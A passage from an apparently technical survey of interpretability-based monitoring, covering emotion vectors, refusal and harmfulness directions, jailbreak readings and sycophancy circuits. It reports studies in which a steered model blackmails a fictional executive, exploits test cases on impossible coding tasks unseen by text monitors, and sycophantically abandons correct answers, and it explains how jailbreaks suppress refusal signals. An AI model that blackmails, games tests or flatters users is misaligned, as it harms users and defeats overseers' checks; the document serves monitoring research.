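The effects are large for a vector only 5 percent as long as the typical stream, and they run in opposite directions, as expected if desperation makes the model more willing to threaten Kyle. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. A lower rate doesn't always mean better behavior. When the researchers steered strongly toward "angry" or away from "calm", the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail because it gave up the model's leverage.

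In a second test, the model faced programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Across seven tasks, it cheated in about 5 percent of runs when researchers steered "desperate" at a strength of −0.1, and in about 70 percent at +0.1. In one example steered toward "desperate", the model wrote a shortcut that exploited the test cases, but its reasoning showed no sign of desperation. A monitor that searched the text for emotional language would have missed the state the researchers had added.

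These results are the paper's best evidence for treating an emotion vector as part of behavioral intent, but they are weaker evidence about where to read it. The researchers steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, so the vector could have acted while the model was reading the emails, reasoning or writing its answer. The results also don't establish that the model's natural level of desperation caused the blackmail in the unsteered runs.

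For the unsteered model, the evidence is correlational. The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even at the last token before the reply. All 50 runs of a version have the same activations at that token, so a monitor can use the reading to rank the versions by risk but not to predict which runs will end in blackmail.

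### What would set off an emotion alarm

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using the probes as live monitors and applying extra scrutiny or human review when they detect strong desperation or anger. Such an alarm would be wrong in some of their own transcripts. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading rises sharply when the model reads a message in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. The desperation is Kyle's, and the model hasn't yet decided anything. The reading is high again later, when the Assistant reasons toward blackmail.

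Monitoring only the Assistant's tokens, and not the emails, would remove the first alarm but not others. When a user describes a plan for suicide, the "desperate" vector is strongly active in the reply that urges them to call a crisis line. The "angry" vector is active when the model refuses to help design features meant to addict children. In both cases the vector matches the tone of a reply that most developers would want. An emotion probe in the right place can therefore detect the emotion of the coming reply without revealing much about whether the reply is harmful.

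The opposite error is also possible. The ordinary "angry" reading is low while the Assistant writes its carefully polite blackmail email, but a separate "anger deflection" vector is active. The researchers built the deflection vectors from dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and displays another, and the vectors seem to represent an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker does not express. Steering with them had only modest or insignificant effects on blackmail, so there is little evidence that "anger deflection" helps to cause a veiled threat, though it might still help to flag one.

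### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors track the emotion of the current phrase or the one about to come, and their readings can change within a sentence. A person who receives terrible news, by contrast, usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the conversation was about something else.

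The researchers generated dialogues of five kinds, in which the speaker openly shows an emotion, hides it, talks about a neutral topic, writes a story with a different emotion, or discusses someone else's feelings. A short introduction describes what the speaker really feels. They trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from the speaker's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker felt. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39 percent for neutral topics to 83 percent for discussions of other people, far above the 7 percent expected by chance.

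The probe failed on ordinary documents, where its readings were very low overall and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognizable emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The introductions may also have helped it, because a model can look back at an emotion stated there without maintaining a mood of its own. Held-out accuracy could not reveal either problem, because the test dialogues were generated the same way as the training dialogues.

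A lasting state may still exist in a form a linear probe cannot find. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest it could be nonlinear, or that the model could store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. In either case, a monitor cannot treat one early reading as the Assistant's mood for the rest of the conversation. It would have to take a new reading at each reply, and probably during the reply as well.

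### Evidence from open models

The sensory and action labels come from a study of one model by the company that trained it. Outside researchers cannot inspect Sonnet 4.5's weights, but they have tested some of the study's other findings on open models.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the same method to build the vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a 46-layer base model from Google, with 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. In the original study, the main direction along which the 171 vectors varied correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at r = 0.81. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.72 at layer 31, also two-thirds of the way through the model.

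The pattern of similarities among the vectors was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34, at depth fractions of 0.59 to 0.74. This is reassuring for a builder who wants to read emotion in that range, but it doesn't show which layers represent the coming reply, because "joyful" can stay close to "happy" at every depth while the text that activates both changes. Much of the pattern is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has run. The pattern in the embeddings had a similarity of 0.88 to the pattern at layer 31, where 1 is a perfect match.

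The early layers appear to contain almost no emotion when read with the logit lens, although their emotion vectors already have much of the same structure as those in later layers. Hollowell ranked Gemma's 256,000 tokens by how strongly each emotion vector favored them, then checked the rank of the emotion's own word. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23.

Hollowell also found that, on natural text, 53 percent of the vectors had their highest reading on a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages usually did express the matching emotion, so an alarm that averages readings over a passage should be more reliable than one that fires on the highest token. Hollowell did no steering, and could not test the reply's emotion because a base model has no assistant's turn.

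The best depth for reading emotion also varies between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the main direction among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness in two small chat models. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, the match was near zero through the first half of the model and passed 0.60 at layer 21. In the 42-layer Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked at layer 13 or 16, depending on which model had written the stories, and then weakened. Applying the two-thirds rule to Gemma-4-E4B would mean reading at layer 28, well past the peak. Pleasantness may still be readable there in another direction, because the overall arrangement of the vectors changed little between layers. Neither result comes from a causal test.

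Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on layers of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to tell apart the emotions in Reddit comments. Accuracy peaked at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma (depth fraction 0.48) and layer 27 of 32 in Mistral (0.84). Each model had to name the emotion in each comment, and the classifiers used only comments that the model had labeled correctly. The emotion in the text therefore always matched the word the model was about to output, so the peaks don't show which of the two the classifiers detected.

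Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tested causal effects by adding emotion vectors to nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier found the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons, so emotion vectors can change the tone of what much smaller models write. But Jeong added each vector at every layer at once, so the experiment does not show which depth matters. Testing that would require steering one layer or a narrow band of layers at a time, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for preferences.

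## Harmful requests: recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, and it can refuse a harmless one. Researchers at first paid little attention to these cases because they often used one direction in the residual stream to measure both how harmful a request was and how likely the model was to refuse it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at each layer and each formatting token after the user's message. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased and best caused them when added, while changing little else. Erasing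 this direction from every layer made the models comply with harmful requests, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These interventions show that the direction can cause refusal, but not that it measures harmfulness. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and accept nearly all harmless ones, so the same labels separate harmful from harmless instructions and refused from accepted ones about equally well. The toy probe had the same flaw because it was trained only on injections that the agent obeyed. The yoga reply is also ambiguous, because the added vector may have led the model to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then gave a reason.

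### Four groups of prompts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for prompts whose harmfulness did not match whether the model refused them. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the user's message are missing. The last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt can both draw on the full request, so the formatting tokens in between seemed to contribute to the refusal.

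The researchers sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse), into four groups. Two of the groups served as references: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. For any other request, they compared its activation h with the mean activation of each reference group:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless).

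If the two cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, then s is 0.2 and the request lies closer to the refused harmful group. The other two groups, on which the model made a mistake, show what determines the clusters.

| Request | Nearest group at the last instruction token | Nearest group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

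Activations therefore cluster by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's response at the last prompt token, just before the reply. Sonnet 4.5's emotion readings also best matched the coming text at that position. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for neighboring tokens, averaged over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistakes, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, clustered by harmfulness in every model tested, so a monitor that reads one token too early or too late may measure something other than harmfulness.

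The summary also includes an objection to this reading of the clusters. The clusters alone can't rule out that the model still represents harmfulness at the last prompt token, but incorrectly. An accepted harmful request would then lie near the harmless ones because the model had classified it as harmless, which would also explain why the model accepted it.

### The reply inversion task

To settle the question, Zhao and colleagues computed a second direction, the harmfulness direction, by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones at the last instruction token. According to their slides, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not distinguish them.

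The reply inversion task changes the question so that recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words:

1. The researchers take a harmless request, such as making a cake, and ask whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without steering, the model answers "No".
3. When the researchers add the harmfulness direction, the answer changes to "Certainly".
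4. When they add the refusal direction instead, the answer generally stays "No".

If the refusal direction represented harm, step 4 should also have produced "Certainly". However, a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The researchers therefore ran the task on harmful requests, where the unsteered answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. Both vectors affect the answer, but in opposite ways, which is hard to explain if both represent harm.

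A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The author who replied agreed that the refusal direction's effect may be shallow, directly eliciting words of refusal whose meaning depends on context. If so, a reading along this direction is evidence about how the reply will begin, and a reply can begin with words of refusal and still help.

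The result has held up only in part, and the causal evidence for two separate directions is stronger for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent in a first test but none in a stricter test that matched the vector's length and added a random direction for comparison.

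### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness clusters into a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by the cluster closest to its activation, so it needs no second model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, they report an accuracy of 75 percent for Latent Guard and 17.8 percent for Llama Guard. Across jailbreak types, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better. It was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

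Models' harmfulness readings also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues attacked the models themselves, fine-tuning them to accept harmful instructions. The researchers report little effect on the refusal readings either, so a monitor that relied on those could indicate a refusal when the fine-tuned model is about to comply.

Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts in that comparison. The harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a harm detector needs training examples from every category it should cover.

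### How far apart the two directions are at each layer

While the four-group experiment mainly compared tokens, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared layers. It extracted the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the last prompt token, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both, so the two directions differ only in the token position they were read from. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar near layer 12 (depth fraction 0.38) and least similar in layers 20 to 28 (0.63 to 0.88). A probe near layer 12 will therefore tend to respond to both harm and refusal, even if it reads the right token.

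In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the 28 layers, with no peak in the middle, and rises sharply at the last layer. Yet the same paper's comparison of five model families lists Qwen and Mistral among the models whose prompt directions are most entangled. Builders should measure the similarity in their own model.

Chua and colleagues also measured both concepts in the reply, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. For harm, they subtracted the activations for harmless replies from those for harmful ones. For refusal, they subtracted the activations for harmful replies from those for refusals. They obtained the harmful replies by erasing the refusal direction. At layer 27 of Llama, the prompt and reply versions of each concept pointed in similar directions, while harm and refusal were nearly at right angles. At the same layer of Qwen, the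 reply versions of harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.69, so they would be hard for a monitor to tell apart there.

To choose layers, the researchers multiplied four numbers:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the reply) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in reply)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in reply)|.

For example, if the four cosines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If the first cosine, which compares the directions in the prompt, were 0.8 instead, the score would be about 0.04. The layers selected using this score were 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, between 75% and 88% of the way through each model. The curves for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models overlapped when plotted by depth fraction. However, the score depends only on angles between vectors, so a layer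 that scores well might still be poor for detecting either concept.

HARC is a training method that makes harmful inputs activate the harm and refusal directions together. It cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak on Llama from 43.0 to 9.2 percent, and refusals of harmless prompts on one test from 10.9 to 3.5 percent. It also makes the two directions more similar in the layers it trains, so a developer who uses it would have to rebuild any monitor that depends on the difference between them.

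Unrelated directions can have a high cosine at the last prompt token because the activations there vary in so few directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that they effectively use only 8 to 15 independent directions in each of four models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in the three models reported. For OLMo-3-7B, the chance level for the cosine between two directions at this token was 0.41, whereas two unrelated directions in the full stream typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

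### Harm in the middle layers, refusal in the late ones

The refusal direction in these comparisons came from prompts that differ in harmfulness. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) instead built theirs from the model's behavior, comparing its refusals with its compliant replies. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, in six languages. Models like this may refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language with less training data.

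The model detects harm in much the same way in English and the Indian languages, whose harm directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 at layer 11. Refusals and compliant replies differed most along the harm direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. But the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change was largest at the end of the model, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth may not be specific to refusal, since the researchers note that activations at layer 18 are unusually large.

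Kompella and Mahajan tested how detecting harm leads to refusal by adding the harm direction at layer 10 and using the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal word.

| Layer | Change in the refusal word's log-probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The injection made the refusal word about five times as likely at layer 10, but no more likely at the output. The researchers say the signal fades within about two layers, though by their figures most of it remains at layer 12 and disappears after that. The word was extremely unlikely at the output with or without the injection (log-probability below −38), so this is a weak test of whether the model would eventually refuse.

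Adding the harm direction again at every generated token did cause refusals. The model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously obeyed, but only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced a refusal rate of about 13 percent. In a separate comparison of layers, steering caused refusals in 93 percent of cases at layer 8, 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. The harm direction therefore causes refusal as well as representing content, and it has most of its influence before the late layers, where refusal is easiest to see. Adding the late refusal direction, by contrast, caused refusal in at most one of five attempts.

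Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar order in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They examined what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the stream. Probes could detect harm in the attention updates from early layers onward in both base and chat models. Post-training did not consistently make harm easier to detect.

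For refusal they used the logit lens, comparing the scores of refusal words R with those of compliance words C:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logits of R) − log Σ exp(logits of C).

A module "writes" refusal if its update raises this number more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. For example, an MLP that raises it by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones writes 2.5 units of harm-specific refusal. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23 percent of the positive MLP writing in the base models and 64 percent in the chat models.

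The logit lens favors late layers because it only shows what already lines up with output words. That bias can't fully explain the result, since the same lens showed much less late writing in the base models. However, the base and chat measurements used different formats and read positions. In six pairs tested on identical inputs, the MLPs still wrote refusal more strongly after post-training, but the depth varied.

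A decision visible at one layer can still change later. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, yet running or skipping a single later layer sometimes determined whether the model refused. These reversals were rare, with six combinations of prompt and layer changing from a safe refusal to a harmful answer and 170 remaining refusals. The layer at which the decision becomes fixed also varies by model. When Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from harmless requests into matching harmful ones, this consistently moved Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal at layers below 15 but not at layer 16. The same change still affected OLMo-3-7B at the corresponding layer.

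Models that reason before answering can settle whether to refuse even later, at a different token. In the six such models that Weng and colleagues tested, harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the models wrote only a weak refusal signal until the token just before the visible answer. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis favoring refusal, the model refused all seven harmless requests it had previously accepted. In such models, the reasoning can still reverse the decision that a refusal probe reads at the end of the prompt.

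### When a model is talked into complying

A jailbreak could work by keeping the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or by keeping it from refusing once it has recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading overall, while the harmfulness reading stayed high for some. Chua and colleagues examined successful prompts from three families of jailbreak at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern for each family.

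| Jailbreak family | Harm at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last prompt token | Harm during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below harmless prompts | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Similar to harmless prompts | Similar to harmless prompts | Moderate |

In the PAIR row, the model complied despite high refusal readings, which is a problem for any monitor that treats those readings as the model's decision. Weng and colleagues found nearly the opposite for PAIR: some of the harm signal remained, but the refusal signal written by the modules was weak. They tested other models and measured the updates from individual modules instead of the whole stream. Which signal a jailbreak suppresses may therefore depend on the model and on the measurement.

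The readings during the reply are more encouraging, since the model represents harmful content as it writes it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. But Chua and colleagues took each family's reading at the token where it peaked. The signal will probably be weaker for a monitor that has to choose a token without knowing where the peak will fall.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal that needs no trained probe. They applied the logit lens at each token of a prompt and calculated the entropy of the predicted next token,

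H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

which is high when the lens spreads its probability over many tokens. They then measured how steadily the entropy rose or fell along the prompt. If it goes from 5 to 4 to 4.5 to 3, for example, it falls in two of three steps, which gives a score of 0.67 for a downward trend. Averaged over three models, this kind of signal was strongest about 69 percent of the way through, at layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Gemma-7b. The AUROC there was 0.941, 0.941 and 0.759. The useful range was broad, from about 50 to 85 percent of the depth, and in Qwen the last layer still scored 0.929.

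This peak is close to the depths where others have found refusal, but it provides little evidence about the decision to comply. The researchers didn't check whether the models complied with any prompt, and the Llama and Gemma models were base models without the usual training to refuse. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUROC fell below chance, to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. A later section covers detectors that respond to wording in this way.

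In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), Mohammad fitted a harm direction at every layer and measured it at the last token. The measurement rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts and stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. A small classifier that used the shape of this curve scored 98.4 out of 100 on jailbreak detection, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The best guard model tested scored 96.9. Because the labels describe the prompts and not the model's responses, the rising curve could reflect recognition of harm, preparation to refuse, or both.

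A forum post by Hoffend (2025), a student working alone, reports a different curve for jailbreaks in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. Hoffend measured how much more a prompt's activation differed from a comparison prompt's than a simple paraphrase's did. For ordinary harmful requests, the difference peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6 to 13 percent before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51 percent. This fits the idea that late layers override a recognition of harm, but the evidence is weak. Hoffend did not test harmless prompts with the same unusual formatting. In the post's jailbreak example, both prompts make the same request and only one adds the attack's wording, so the difference between them measures the model's response to that wording, not to harm.

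### What each reading catches and misses

A monitor can use these readings to tell whether the model is refusing a harmful request, complying with one, or refusing a harmless one.

| Reading | Hostile request, resisted | Hostile request, obeyed | Harmless request, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at the last instruction token, middle layers | Raises an alarm | Raises an alarm unless the prompt hides the harm | Stays silent |
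| Last prompt token, at a layer where the two directions are similar | Reads high | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Refusal at the last prompt token, late layers | Shows a refusal | Usually looks like an ordinary accepted request | Shows a refusal |
| Harm in the first tokens of the reply, late layers | Untested | Raises an alarm once the reply has begun | Untested |

Suppose a model receives 1,000 hostile requests and refuses 950. A perfect harm probe raises 1,000 alarms, 950 of them for requests the model correctly refuses. These alarms help identify users who attempt misuse, but not the model's failures. A perfect refusal probe distinguishes the 50 hostile requests the model obeys from the 950 it refuses, but not from the harmless requests it accepts. An alarm that fires only when the harm score is high and the refusal score is low would identify those 50. An alarm for low harm and high refusal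 scores would identify harmless requests that the model mistakenly refuses.

Harmless requests that a model refuses may not have low harm readings in absolute terms. Weng and colleagues found that these requests score higher on harm than harmless requests the model answers but lower than typical harmful ones, so the choice of threshold between refused harmless requests and harmful ones matters.

The same researchers tested harm and refusal readings together in eight models. They trained a classifier on the readings to decide whether to add a reminder to the prompt about safety, helpfulness or both. They averaged three error rates: compliance with previously successful jailbreaks, refusal of ordinary harmless requests, and refusal of harmless requests that the model had previously refused. The average was 38.1 percent with harm readings alone, 35.0 percent with refusal readings alone and 30.3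 percent with both. The remaining errors are substantial, and some come from reminders that failed to change the reply, not from faulty readings.

The combined alarm also fails on prompts like those in the CodeAttack family, where both readings resemble those of a harmless request. To catch these prompts, a monitor has to check the reply too, after the model has begun to write the harmful answer.

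## Sycophancy: the user's opinion and the model's answer

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have closely studied the case where a model answers a question correctly on its own but switches when the user states a wrong opinion. The user's opinion and the model's answer can then be the same letter, so a probe that detects "B" just before the reply may be detecting either one. Six studies have looked for this switch using different methods. Most used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be compared.

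### A late switch under the logit lens

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the main condition, the user first said they believed one of the wrong answers. The models then chose that answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

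To find where the preference forms, the researchers applied the logit lens at the answer position and rescaled the logits of the four letters at each layer:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 3 and 1, then B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first 10 layers. The scores with and without an opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19 (depth fraction 0.59). When the user had stated an opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead. The lens therefore doesn't show the model first favoring the correct answer and then switching away from it, which the word "overridden" might suggest.

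Wang and colleagues then patched activations between runs with and without the opinion. Copying from the run without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47 percent. They patched only the layer where the two runs' lens distributions differed most. They identify it as layer 32, the last, although elsewhere they say the difference peaks at around layer 23. By the last layer, the residual stream contains the result of everything the model has computed, so the patch shows that the late state causes the answer but not when that state formed.

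Users who claimed to be beginners or experts influenced the models about equally. The researchers concluded that the models don't encode expertise, because activations for the different levels overlap at layer 32. An earlier layer, or the tokens where the user describes the expertise, could still hold the information. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attributing the wrong answer to a Stanford professor instead of to the user raised Qwen2.5-7B's sycophancy from 38.3 to 83.9 percent on questions it had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's rate barely changed, at 50.5 and 50.7 percent.

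### Three prompts and two patching curves

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, repeated the lens analysis and then patched one layer after another. They used science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU and wrote three versions of each prompt. In their example, the correct answer is (D), helium:

1. The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options, and the model answers D.
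2. The deceptive prompt adds the user's belief that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model answers B.
3. The label-swapped prompt has no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options, so that helium becomes (B). The model again answers B, this time correctly.

The second and third prompts both change the output from D to B, but only the second does so through an opinion. Any difference between them should therefore reflect how the model processes the opinion rather than how it looks up an answer. Every prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer. The researchers read and patched the stream at the prompt's last token.

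In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gave each of the four answer letters a probability near 25 percent through layer 16. From layer 17 on, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, and that of the user's letter rose in the deceptive run. This matches the earlier finding of a late switch.

For the patching, the researchers copied the plain run's stream into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The share of the original preference that a patch at layer ℓ restores is

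R(ℓ) = (Δ after patching − Δ in the changed run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the changed run).

Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the deceptive run. If a patch leaves D ahead by 1, then R is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. An R of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an R of 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference.

R stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped in the label-swapped run, but it began to rise at about layer 12 in the deceptive run. The layers in between, at depth fractions from about 0.38 to 0.5, contain a cause of the wrong answer that the lens can't detect.

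When a patch overwrites the last token's stream at layer 8, later layers can still copy the opinion from the user's message, so the model still gives the wrong answer. By layer 14, some of the layers that copy the opinion have already run, and a patch there removes what they wrote. R therefore rises at the depth where the opinion reaches the last token.

Chen and colleagues call this step opinion registration. In the later step, which they call answer retrieval, the model writes an answer into the stream in a form that lines up with the unembedding matrix. The lens detects answer retrieval but misses opinion registration, just as it missed the injection in the toy stream. Chen and colleagues found the same order in Mistral-7B, where retrieval begins after layer 17 of 32 (0.53), and in Gemma-2-9B, where it begins after layer 27 of 42 (0.64).

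### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which selects and copies information from earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues patched the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately and found two groups. Certain heads before layer 17, called opinion heads, affected the deceptive run but had little effect on the label-swapped run. The answer retrieval heads, at layer 17 and later, affected both runs. The effects of late heads in the two runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85, compared with 0.26 for early heads).

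Linear probes on the heads' outputs support this division.

| Output of | Plain run | Deceptive run |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | Neither answer strongly | The user's wrong answer |
| Answer retrieval heads | The correct answer | The user's wrong answer |

In the deceptive run, a probe reads the same letter from both groups, but that letter is the user's opinion in the first group and the answer the model is about to give in the second. Only the plain run shows this difference.

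The opinion heads could carry the wrong answer itself, in a form the lens can't decode, or only a pointer to whichever option the user favored. An experiment tested this by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, each with its own wrong opinion. Copying an answer retrieval head's output substantially raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that the head mostly carries a pointer that loses its meaning outside its own prompt. Part of the difference could also arise because opinion heads influence the output only through later layers. If the pointer account is right, a tuned lens would also have trouble decoding the answer, because it applies the same correction to every prompt and can't look up which answer a pointer refers to.

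Removing the opinion heads' influence removes most of the sycophancy. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential heads with those from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent. In the other two models, the signal was spread across more heads, and replacing ten of them reduced the share to 18.6 percent in Mistral and 23.0 percent in Gemma.

Ablation is cruder, because setting a head's output to zero also removes whatever else the head does. Even so, ablating a single head raised Llama's accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6. The heads therefore matter much more for following the opinion than for answering the question.

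They also respond to more than a repeated letter. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. A monitor built on these heads might therefore detect an opinion across many phrasings, at least in factual questions with one stated opinion.

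### "Are you sure?"

A user can also push back without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues had the user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and kept the questions on which the model switched its answer. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Several heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer, which lets another replace it. Gemma-2-9B switched its answer on only 0.8 percent of questions, too few for them to test it.

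Probe readings from the pushback heads could easily mislead a monitor. A strong signal for the correct answer would normally suggest that the model is about to give it, but these heads apparently make that answer less likely.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes at each layer to classify whether the model abandoned or kept a correct answer in its reply. In Gemma, probe accuracy was already high in the early layers and peaked in the middle, at 99.6 percent for the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3 percent for the MLPs at around layer 10.

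This peak comes before layer 17, where answers emerge in Llama-3.1-8B, but the two layer numbers come from different models and measure different things. It also matters which token the probes read, but Genadi and colleagues do not state this in their main text. Their example of a sycophantic reply begins by apologizing and telling the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" If the probes read any of those words, they could score well by detecting an apology that the model has already written, which would also explain the high accuracy in early layers.

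Steering with the probes' directions worked best in the attention heads, where it lowered the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7 to 25.0 percent and Gemma's share from 40.7 to 34.4 percent. Steering Llama's residual stream lowered its share only to 44.2 percent, no better than the 42.7 percent from adding random directions to the attention heads. A near-perfect probe in the residual stream therefore did not mean that steering would work well there. A later section examines this mismatch for sycophancy and other concepts.

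### Pressure from several models and the frozen probe

When several models exchange answers, the wrong opinion can come from other models. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 400 humanities questions it could answer, each with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. The prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", and all readings came from the token just before the answer.

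They trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the correct letter, using only prompts without pressure. They then froze the probes and applied them to prompts with pressure. With four options, a probe that can no longer detect the correct letter should be right about 25 percent of the time.

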